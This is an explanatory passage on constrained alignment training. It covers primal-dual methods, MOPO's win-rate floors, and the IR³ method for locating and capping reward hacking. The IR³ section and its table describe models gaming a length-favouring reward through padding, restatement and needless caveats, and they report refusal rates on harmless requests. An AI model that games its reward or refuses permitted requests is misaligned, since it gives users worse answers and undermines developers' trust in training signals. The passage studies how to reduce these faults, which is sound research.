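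### The policy at the end of training

The objection about averaging over training can also be answered while keeping the multiplier. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) starts from a simple game that shows the problem. One player chooses x to make the product x × y large, while the other chooses y to make it small. The solution is x = y = 0. If both players repeatedly take small steps in their preferred directions at the same time, they circle the solution and drift outwards. With a step size of 0.1, they are about 145 times as far from it after 1,000 steps as at the start.

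The oscillation between policy and multiplier described earlier works in a similar way. A KL penalty makes the problem better behaved for the policy but not for the multiplier, so it doesn't guarantee that the oscillation dies out.

Li and colleagues make each update in two stages. The algorithm first computes a predicted policy and multiplier. It then goes back and updates the policy using the predicted multiplier, and the multiplier using the predicted policy. The damped update described earlier has the same purpose but changes only the multiplier's rule.

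The final policy provably converges to the best one if the model can represent any probability distribution over replies. For real networks, the proof guarantees only that it gets close, within a distance that depends on estimation errors and on what the network can't represent. The final policy could therefore miss a quality floor by a small amount, so a developer would still need to test it.

Another option is to save policies throughout the run and deploy the best one that passes a test. But the more policies are tested, the more likely it is that one below the floor will pass by chance. If 20 policies are all slightly below the floor and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of passing, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one will pass. The chosen policy therefore needs a final test on fresh prompts.

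### What a tighter limit costs

When a multiplier settles, its value is the rate at which the best net reward falls as the floor rises. In the example with A, B and C, the multiplier is 0.74 at a floor of 0.60, so raising the floor to 0.61 lowers the best net reward by about 0.0074. At a floor of 0.91, the multiplier is 1.00, so an increase of the same size lowers it more. The mean proxy reward drops from 0.57 at the first floor to 0.35 at the second.

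The multiplier is useful to a developer who isn't sure where to set the floor. A multiplier near zero means that the floor barely reduces the reward and could probably be higher. A multiplier that keeps rising suggests that training can't find a policy that meets the floor. The multiplier only measures lost proxy reward, though, and that loss may not matter if the policy was earning the reward by hacking.

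The primal-dual DPO method of Du and colleagues shows what a multiplier does to individual replies. Its second stage adjusts the new model so that the implied cost of each reply,

(β / λ) × log(probability under the helpfulness model / probability under the new model)

predicts which of two replies people found more harmful. Suppose reply 1 is one cost point worse than reply 2. With β = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, the new model cuts the odds of reply 1 against reply 2 by a factor of about 1.6. With λ = 0.5, it cuts them by a factor of about 150. A tighter limit calls for a larger multiplier and therefore moves the model further away from the one trained for helpfulness.

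Du and colleagues report tests on harmful requests and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers. They also mention constraints unrelated to harm, such as keeping a teaching assistant from using course material that students haven't reached yet.

### Floors on secondary objectives

MOPO, the method Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues present in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025; ICML 2026), comes closer to a quality floor. It maximises one primary objective while keeping others above stated minimums. The researchers describe a user who wants an answer to be helpful, harmless, concise and imaginative at once, and they doubt that anyone could say what a weighting of "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" means.

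MOPO's floors are minimum win rates. For each objective, the win rate is the probability that people would prefer the policy's reply to a comparison policy's. A developer could maximise helpfulness while requiring a win rate of at least 0.5 on readability, so that the policy's text reads, on average, at least as well as the comparison policy's. Using win rates avoids the problem of an arbitrary zero. However, the floor depends on the comparison policy's quality, so it would allow flaws that the comparison policy already has.

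In the basic version, each floor has its own multiplier. MOPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so it can overestimate a win rate. Agnihotri and colleagues therefore apply the floor to a pessimistic estimate. They reweight the data to make the estimated win rate as low as possible, while keeping the KL divergence between the new and old weights below a chosen limit.

Suppose half of the sampled replies have a win probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.3, so the average is 0.60. With a KL budget of 0.02, the least favourable reweighting gives about 60 per cent of the weight to the worse half, and the average drops to 0.54. The policy would meet a floor of 0.55 on the plain estimate but fail it on the pessimistic one. A larger budget gives more protection but makes training more conservative.

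Agnihotri and colleagues ran a synthetic test in which they knew the best possible trade-offs. They found that DPO on either objective alone, or on a weighted mix, missed many of these trade-offs, while the constrained approach came close to them. They also report that seven-billion-parameter models trained with MOPO beat models trained with other methods on every objective. These results are good reasons to take secondary floors seriously, although win rates are still averages.

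### Removing, penalising or capping a learned fault

All of these methods need a separate measure of harm or quality. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, instead try to find the faulty part of the reward itself. They compare the replies of a reward-trained model with those of the model it came from, then train a network to produce a score that explains the difference. This score estimates what the training rewarded.

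A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, splits this score into many features, each of which adds to or subtracts from the total. Beigi and colleagues count a feature as part of the hacking component if it contributes far more than usual to the score on a few hundred known examples of reward hacking. For a reward that favoured long answers, they found features for restating points, padding lists and adding needless caveats.

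They then fine-tuned the model in four ways:

- Removal trains on the rest of the score and ignores the hacking component.
- The penalty also subtracts a fixed multiple of the hacking component.
- The cap keeps the mean hacking component below a limit, using a multiplier. The limit is typically 10 to 20 per cent of the original level.
- Distillation samples several replies, picks the best by the penalised score, discards it if it relies too much on hacking, and trains the model to imitate the rest.

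The next table compares the first three with ordinary PPO and a KL penalty. True reward comes from a gold model, and the gap is the proxy reward minus the true reward. The win rate compares replies of similar length.

| Method | True reward | Gap | Win rate | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3.52 | 1.86 | 50.0% | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| KL penalty | 3.78 | 1.42 | 54.8% | 18.2% | 88.2% |
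| Removal | 4.21 | 0.62 | 63.5% | 10.8% | 90.8% |
| Penalty | 4.38 | 0.41 | 67.2% | 8.2% | 91.2% |
| Cap | 4.35 | 0.45 | 68.5% | 8.8% | 90.9% |

The penalty did slightly better than the cap on four of these five measures, and the cap did slightly better on the other. The cap was also slightly ahead on a sixth, the share of replies that were both longer and worse than an alternative (0.15 against 0.16). Beigi and colleagues give no error ranges for these results and treat the two methods as roughly equal, as theory would predict for a limit on a mean.

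The claimed advantage of the cap is that developers don't have to tune the penalty weight. They still have to choose the limit, but a limit such as 15 per cent of the original hacking is easier to interpret than a weight.

Both methods did better than removal on every measure. A likely reason is that the model had already learned to hack before fine-tuning began, and removal, like OpenAI's removal of the goblin reward, doesn't discourage an existing habit. The KL penalty in this stage also keeps the policy close to that starting model.

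Distillation did worse than removal on most measures, but Beigi and colleagues estimate that it achieved about 80 per cent of the gains with half the computation. Their table lists its win rate as 71.8 per cent, which would be the best. This is probably a misprint, because they highlight the cap's 68.5 per cent as the best result and rank distillation last of the four.

The cap limits one known cause of bad text but sets no minimum for the text itself, so it is not a quality floor. A model could stay within the cap and still write poorly for another reason. The method also requires examples of the hacking, so a developer has to notice the fault before capping it.
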